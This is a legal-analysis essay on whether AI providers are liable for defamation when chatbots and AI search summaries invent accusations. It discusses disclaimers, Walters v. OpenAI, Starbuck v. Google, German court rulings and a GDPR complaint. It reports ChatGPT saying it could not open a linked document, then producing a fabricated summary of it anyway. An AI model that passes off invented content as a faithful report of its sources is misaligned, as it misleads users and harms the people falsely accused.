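The results change if the club's auditor really has mistakenly accused Orrick, and the newspaper prints "The auditor has accused Orrick, and she denies it". An American court would still apply the repetition rule. Neither privilege fits well, because an audit of a private club is not an official proceeding and Orrick is not a public figure. But she might well lose anyway, because a newspaper that relies on an auditor is not obviously negligent.

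The English newspaper could argue that it had endorsed neither side, and that the auditor's findings gave grounds for an investigation. If the judge read the article that way, the newspaper could win without proving a theft. The German newspaper would already have asked Orrick for her response and printed it, and the auditor's findings would give it some evidence. Its main difficulty would be showing that the matter was important enough.

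### The case for protecting hedged reports

The repetition rule troubles many journalists because it can make them liable for an entirely accurate sentence. Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* argues that good journalism sometimes requires a news organisation to publish an accusation it has not verified, along with the denial. The more outrageous an accusation by a powerful person, the more voters may need to know that he made it. Buell would extend protection for such reports to accusations from disreputable people and websites, since these also influence public debate. A newspaper also has to repeat a rumour to explain that it is false.

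Fear of liability can also stop the media from publishing true reports. A newspaper may believe an accusation but be unable to prove it in court, which is partly why the US Supreme Court made claimants prove falsity in many cases against the media. In *Thoma v. Luxembourg* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that journalists do not have to formally distance themselves from every damaging statement they quote.

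The Court of Appeal in *Chase* rejected a human rights argument from *The Sun*'s lawyers. The judges thought that other defences in English law already protected responsible journalism, and that requiring a newspaper to prove the substance of a damaging accusation did not restrict the press too much. They also contrasted publishers, who can usually wait, with police officers, who often have to act on a suspicion before they know whether it is right.

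The free-speech argument is strongest when someone has actually made the accusation. If a minister falsely accuses a rival of fraud, the public learns something about the minister from a report of the accusation. But if nobody has accused Orrick, readers learn nothing true about anyone from a report of an allegation against her.

A newspaper that wants the protection of neutral reportage must at least know whose accusation it is reporting, and it is reasonable to ask the same of a provider. A provider could reply that its system cannot always tell accusations someone actually made from ones it invented, and that the threat of lawsuits would lead it to suppress both. This is a serious problem, and newspapers face it too.

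## Whether a general warning defeats a legal claim

A provider sued over an invented accusation usually can't point to a source, but it can often point to a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Its argument has four steps:

1. The user saw the warning.
2. The user therefore knew that any answer might be false.
3. A reasonable reader who knows this does not take an answer as a statement of fact.
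4. Words that no reasonable reader takes as a statement of fact cannot defame anyone.

The fourth step is well established in American law, which protects satire and obvious exaggeration on this ground. The third is harder to accept. Readers of satire understand that the writer is not trying to report what happened, but a chatbot's user expects a factual answer and learns from the warning only that some answers are wrong. Newspapers and witnesses are sometimes wrong too. The warning would also be accurate whether a chatbot got one answer in twenty wrong or nineteen in twenty, and a reasonable reader would treat those chatbots very differently.

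### One journalist in Georgia

The argument's main success so far is *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a trial court in Georgia in May 2025. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor-in-chief of the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, against the attorney general of Washington state. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank, describes the exchange. Riehl pasted in parts of the foundation's complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after two more attempts it produced a summary anyway. The summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

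Walters sued OpenAI. The company asked Judge Tracie Cason to dismiss the case at the outset, and in January 2024 she refused without giving reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. Sixteen months later, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts three independent reasons:

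- ChatGPT's answer did not communicate facts about Walters to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, whether through negligence or through the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove.
- Walters had no damages to recover.

The judge wrote that the first reason "alone is sufficient", according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. It is also the only reason that depends on how the reader understood the warning. In Georgia, a statement can defame someone only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about that person, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The judge considered how "a reasonable user like Riehl", a phrase quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, would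 have understood ChatGPT's answer. Riehl was an unusual user, and the judge did not ask how the general public would have understood the answer.

He knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave what he called "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen OpenAI's warnings repeatedly. In the same conversation, ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the foundation filed the complaint. He sat on the foundation's board, so he could easily find out whether anyone had accused Walters. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's briefing, adds that he had the real complaint to compare with the summary. Within about 90 minutes, he found that the accusation was false.

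A parent asking about Delphine Orrick would have only OpenAI's general warning. If the parent had never caught the chatbot in an error, had no document to check and knew nobody on the committee, little of the judge's reasoning would apply. The ruling is therefore weak support for the idea that a general warning alone stops an answer from being a statement of fact.

The parties also dispute how sceptical Riehl was. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Monroe, 2025), written by Walters's lawyer, quotes Riehl's testimony that he found the answer "very convincing" and was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl consulted his business partner, who agreed that the accusation could be true and suggested asking Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder. Riehl testified that he knew the accusation was false only after speaking to Gottlieb.

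OpenAI relied on the conversation, in which Riehl typed that the answer was completely false and had nothing to do with the complaint. Both accounts could be right. Riehl could see that ChatGPT had misdescribed the complaint in front of him. But ChatGPT had also made up the full text of a different complaint, in which Gottlieb was suing Walters, and Riehl could not tell from reading the real complaint whether the other one existed.

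The judge concluded that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. That may be so, but a person can suspect someone without believing him guilty. An employer who rejects applicants over a 5 percent risk acts on much less than belief. In trying to verify the accusation, Riehl also discussed it with Gottlieb, who knew it was false, and with the business partner, who did not.

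### The other two grounds

The judge held that knowing ChatGPT could make mistakes did not by itself make OpenAI negligent. Otherwise, the company would be liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors and warn users "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut the expert.

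Another claimant, such as Orrick, could do better on this point by calling an expert to testify that the provider could have searched for the supposed source before showing the accusation to anyone. Goldman points out that relying on industry practice favours OpenAI, because the largest company in an industry more or less sets the standards.

Monroe argued that OpenAI's repeated warnings to users that ChatGPT produced falsehoods showed that the company knew it was circulating them, which is what a public figure has to prove. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The judge ruled that a general awareness of errors was not enough. Walters needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI had been able to tell that this particular answer was probably false.

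That seems logically right. A baker who knows that one loaf in a thousand contains a stone does not know that a particular loaf does. But for the same reason, a general warning has little to do with any particular accusation.

Walters also had to prove more than a private person such as Orrick would. The judge treated him as a public figure because of his large radio audience and his work on gun rights. Monroe objected that there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT made up the accusation.

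Damages were the simplest ground. Walters admitted in testimony that he had suffered no actual loss and was not seeking compensation for one. He had also not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages. Monroe replied that a retraction would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not correct a finished conversation. A claimant such as Wolf River Electric, which can name customers who cancelled, would not have the same difficulty showing a loss.

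AEI defends the result for its effect on behaviour. A company that can avoid liability by warning users and reducing errors has a reason to do both, and a journalist who knows that the company won't be liable has a reason to check before publishing. If the journalist publishes the false accusation anyway, the person accused can sue the newspaper. This works reasonably well for journalists but badly for the parent who votes for another treasurer or the employer who discards an application, because neither publishes anything. A line of small print is also much cheaper than preventing errors, so a rule that gave companies full protection for the warning would give them little reason to reduce errors.

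### A gossip's disclaimer

Monroe compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". Few people would think this opening excuses what the gossip says next, and under the repetition rule it would not excuse a newspaper either. Monroe argued that libel law would look very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough.

The comparison with a gossip is generous to OpenAI in one way. The gossip attaches her doubt to a particular story, so her listener learns that this story is uncertain. A reader can't learn from a notice under every answer which answers are uncertain. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI, because the gossip chooses whom to talk about, while nobody at OpenAI chose to accuse Walters. That difference matters to whether OpenAI was at fault, but it doesn't obviously affect what the answer meant to the person who read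 it.

Monroe had a better argument under Georgia law. In an earlier case, *Smith v. Stewart*, the state's Court of Appeals held that labeling a novel "fiction" did not settle whether readers could take a passage as describing a real person. "This is a novel" is a much stronger disclaimer than "AI can make mistakes", because it signals that the author did not set out to report facts. Monroe also addressed the four cases that OpenAI had cited to show that disclaimers make a statement unbelievable. In his account, they concerned opinions, a prediction and advice to be cautious, and none involved a specific factual accusation accompanied by a general warning.

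Eugene Volokh reaches a similar conclusion in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, based on how companies sell their products. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a source of useful information and publicises its high scores in difficult examinations. After persuading customers that the answers are worth paying for, it can hardly argue in court that no sensible person would take them as factual. Volokh also argues that a newspaper could not print a false accusation of a crime and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, even though everyone knows that newspapers make mistakes.

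A provider could reply that newspapers employ people to check what they print, so readers are entitled to expect more of them. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns how much readers should trust each source. Defamation law has never required a source to be highly reliable before its statements count as factual, so a village gossip can defame someone even though she is less reliable than a newspaper.

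Goldman, who thought Walters should never have brought such a weak case, says that if a warning were enough by itself, lawsuits of this kind would be over, since every large provider already displays one. He is cautious about reading the ruling that way, because Walters lost on every point and the judge did not have to decide how much the warnings mattered on their own.

### "Front-page readers" in Munich

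A year later, Munich's first regional court rejected a similar defence in a case that a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries brought over Google's AI Overviews. The judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces what users saw in January 2026 when they searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete had suggested adding that word.

One overview began by falsely confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and that people often perceived it as a scam. It then listed the features of the "mutmaßliche" (presumed) scam. Six days later, another began "Ja, es gibt Hinweise auf Betrugsmaschen" ("Yes, there are indications of scams") and added that many of those affected had reported problems. Together, the overviews used a probability word, several attributions and the claim that indications existed.

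The first source Google listed was a law firm's article warning about other companies, and it did not mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies. The overview had combined the law firm's warning with information about an unrelated business.

The publisher complained to Google on 2 February, first by letter and email and then, at Google's request, through an online form. A search eight days later still produced similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the April hearing, the overviews had changed, and some now included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies.

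Google argued that it had not adopted the content as its own because the links showed users where the information came from. It also argued that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it against the links. The second argument resembles the one that succeeded in Georgia, except that it relies on what users generally know instead of one user's experience.

The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker is usually still liable for a statement that others could disprove. They relied on the German idea of the *Titelseitenleser*, or front-page reader, who sees a magazine's cover at a newsstand and does not open the magazine. If the cover makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it, even if the article inside corrects it. Other German courts had already applied this idea to short teasers on websites and in apps. The judges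 reasoned that the AI Overview was also complete in itself and gave no hint that its contents might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further.

An English court might instead assume that people read the whole article, as the House of Lords did in the *Neighbours* case. The German approach better matches how people use AI summaries, since hardly anybody opens the links.

In response to Google's argument about trust, the judges said that if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. Volokh had made much the same point about ChatGPT. An unreliable summary can still be useful to someone who treats it as a lead. A journalist, for example, might save an hour by learning which five pages to read. But Google shows its overviews to everybody, not only to people who will go on to read the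 pages.

After the ruling, Google said that it works to ensure "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information", according to ASIS International. If that is true, users are usually right to believe an overview, which makes it harder to call them unreasonable for believing one that falsely accuses someone.

The case did not involve a visible warning. The judges found no note of unreliability in the overview itself, though a three-dot menu on the page opened a box with further explanations. ASIS International therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found a disclaimer insufficient. A provider that printed "This summary may be wrong" above the text could argue that one of the court's reasons no longer applied. It would still have to answer the other two, that being able to check a statement does not excuse it and that a summary nobody may rely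 on has little use.

### What the hedges did in Munich

Hedged wording affected some of the legal analysis but did not change the main result. German law protects opinions more strongly than statements of fact, and it normally treats a conclusion as an opinion if the average reader can see that it is a conjecture. The judges classified the general charge of dubious practices as an opinion. They also classified as opinion the claim, under the heading about the "presumed" scam, that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge.

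This did not protect either statement. The judges held that an opinion based on false facts deserves less protection, and the supposed connection with the other companies was false. They also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because the algorithm's text did not express anyone's convictions and offering it was mainly a commercial activity. If other courts follow this reasoning, a provider will get less legal protection than a newspaper columnist from presenting an accusation as an opinion.

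Other claims under the same heading counted as statements of fact despite the word "presumed". They included claims that the company did not unlock digital content customers had paid for and could not be reached by telephone. Google had to show that these were true, and it relied on customers' complaints on review sites. The sites did contain complaints about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, but the judges said that reviews by unknown people did not prove what they alleged. Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them.

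The order forbids Google to claim, in the form used in the overviews, that the publisher commits scams, that it is known for them or that there are "Hinweise" (indications) of them. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges analysed the stronger wording of the first overview and included the weaker "Hinweise" in the same prohibition without discussing that word separately.

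Google won on two smaller points. The claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publisher had not shown it to be false. The judges also refused to ban the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means. They said that neither overview contained it and that readers could at most have drawn that conclusion themselves, although the first overview ended by describing "a known scheme" in almost those words. Under German law, a court can ban an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are bound to infer it. That leaves some room for innuendo, and the experiments with questions and denials suggest that innuendo can do damage too.

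### Whose statement is it?

The Munich court could reach the question of warnings only because it had decided that the overviews were Google's own statements. Under German law, search engines normally have to act on the links they display only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The judges thought that the reasons for this protection did not apply to the overviews. People can use the internet without AI summaries, but not without search results. Google also can't investigate every website, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on.

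They also saw that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue for the damage the false statement caused. It could not ask the law firm to withdraw an accusation that the firm had never made. Orrick would be in the same position if a provider could attribute an invented accusation to "reports" and then disclaim responsibility for what reports contain.

The judges did not decide whether a provider becomes liable only after someone tells it about the false statement, because the publisher had already notified the provider. This question may matter more than anything the court said about warnings for people who discover an accusation late or never.

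Four days later, Berlin's Regional Court II took a different view of AI summaries and rejected claims over trade marks and unfair competition, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker. The judges thought that users understand an AI summary as a digest of other people's websites, and that the search engine merely provides the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach because it considers it closer to how AI search works and to the traditional protection for intermediaries.

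The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin court had to decide whether a summary was the search engine's own commercial communication, and nobody had asked it about a damaging falsehood. Its reasoning also fits some summaries better than others. If a newspaper has falsely accused Orrick and an overview condenses the article, the content can reasonably be described as the newspaper's. If no page accuses her, the accusation can't be attributed to a third party. A user who assumes that the summary comes from other websites is then more misled, because they believe the accusation has sources when it has none.

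An order from Hamburg deals more directly with whether people take a machine's statements as factual. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on public money, and it named news and parliamentary reports as its sources. One association on the list denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly. LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim as untrue after the operator of Grok's account offered no evidence for it.

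The Hamburg judges saw no reason to think that users discount a statement merely because an AI wrote it. They thought users would probably give Grok's answers particular weight, because Grok described them as based on facts. The operator had also adopted the statements by presenting them on its account. The court issued the short order without an oral hearing and didn't discuss any warning in it. But its reasoning raises a problem for step three of the providers' argument, because a warning is only one of the things that a provider tells users about reliability. Someone who has read both "based on facts" and "can make mistakes" could reasonably conclude that the answers are usually right.

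In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the Munich and Hamburg decisions, along with competition law rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm, as part of a wider convergence in Germany. The Berlin decision is a reason for caution about that view. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could clarify who is responsible for AI output, though the case concerns competition law. Google has said it will also appeal against the Munich ruling, which is a preliminary injunction. Because the Munich case concerned companies, it leaves open how a court would weigh a private individual's reputation.

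### Which warning, and who saw it?

Even if a warning could defeat a claim, the provider would have to show that the reader received it. Google has already had trouble with this requirement in the United States.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools that falsely connected him with serious crimes and other misconduct. Google does not claim that any of the statements is true. Eight were worded as reports that other people had accused him, and he says the tools also invented their sources. Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. It argued that, because of its warnings, no reasonable person would have relied on the answers, and that the warnings also showed it had not knowingly or recklessly disregarded the truth.

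Judge Adams (2026) rejected Google's motion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* in July 2026. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warning, and Google had not supplied evidence of one that the court could use at that stage. The judge therefore could not tell what the warning said, how prominent it was, or whether it had been shown to the people who read about Starbuck. Google asked the court to accept the contents of its warnings as established, and the court declined. The question of their effect will come up again once there is evidence.

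Google relied heavily on *Walters*, which it presented as a two-part test of whether a reasonable reader would have been misled and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams answered that the Georgia judge had decided the first part on detailed evidence about one reader, and that no such evidence existed yet in Delaware. Delaware does not require the second part. A claimant there has to show that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, but need not prove that anybody believed it.

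That difference could decide cases in which readers check a claim, as the warnings advise. Riehl checked ChatGPT's answer, which helped OpenAI show that he did not take it as fact. Starbuck says that a woman approached him in 2025 to ask whether an accusation she had seen in a Google AI tool was true. Adams drew nearly the opposite inference from her question, observing that she had evidently not dismissed the accusation at once. Both inferences are reasonable, because people check claims that they neither believe nor reject. A warning that makes readers doubt an accusation leaves them neither believing nor rejecting it, and the accused person may still have to answer their questions.

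Starbuck also says he notified Google about false statements before any of the 22 appeared. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, the second of them two days before the first statement in the lawsuit. The court does not yet know what the letters contained. If they identified the same accusations, a notice that AI can make mistakes would be a poor response to them. Volokh argued in 2023 that a company that learns of a specific false accusation and keeps producing it could be liable for knowing falsehood. In *Walters*, the judge had found no evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew of the false accusation.

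The ruling decided whether Starbuck's case could continue, so the court had to assume that his allegations were true. Some of them may not survive, because they rely on the AI's own answers. These include his figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him and his claim that Google deliberately designed the AI to harm him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams found it possible, at this early stage, that these answers were accurate, but a jury may be harder to persuade.

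Google took the argument further in a January 2026 brief to an Illinois federal court, summarised in Mealey's *Google* (2026). It argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as factual, given the disclaimers, and that the overviews therefore had not defamed the man who was suing. The case appears to be James Keene's, in which the two sides also dispute whether a warning was present. The brief extends the reasoning in *Walters*, which concerned one wary journalist who had a copy of the complaint, to everyone who uses a search engine.

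What ordinary users believe is partly a question of fact, and the experiments on warnings provide little support for Google's position on it. A court may still decide that reasonable readers ought to be more careful than real ones, but it would then be protecting providers by assuming a level of care that few readers show.

### Inaccurate personal data

All of these cases depend on someone other than the accused reading the accusation, which is an obstacle for people who discover one by looking themselves up. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely described him as a convicted murderer. The answer included correct details about his home town and his children, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him.

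In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that also applies in Norway. Under the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. noyb argued that a company that spreads false information about someone cannot meet this duty by adding a small notice that the information may be untrue. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

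This avoids the first three steps of the providers' argument. A warning is meant to change what readers believe, but the duty of accuracy concerns the data. A false entry in a hospital's records would remain inaccurate even if every page carried the words "records may contain errors" and no doctor ever opened the file. Holmen therefore doesn't have to show that a neighbour saw the answer, believed it or treated him differently.

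OpenAI's best reply to the hospital comparison is that it uses data for a different purpose, since the regulation judges accuracy in relation to the purpose for which an organisation uses the data. A hospital keeps records to know facts about its patients, whereas a provider could say that its model only generates plausible text and that the warning makes this clear. But Holmen asked a factual question and received what looked like a factual answer. A provider that offers its chatbot for such questions would struggle to argue that accuracy was never part of the purpose, for much the same reason that Google had trouble in Munich.

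A data protection complaint can also bring a correction without a trial, as it did for Martin Bernklau, but the correction may not last. Removing a sentence from the output is easier than removing whatever in the model produced it. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the internet for information about people, but objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

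The regulation protects only living individuals, so the Munich publisher could not use it and had to base its claim on its business reputation. Wolf River Electric could not have used it either, even in Europe. Orrick could use it if she lived there, and she would not need to find the parent who had asked about her.
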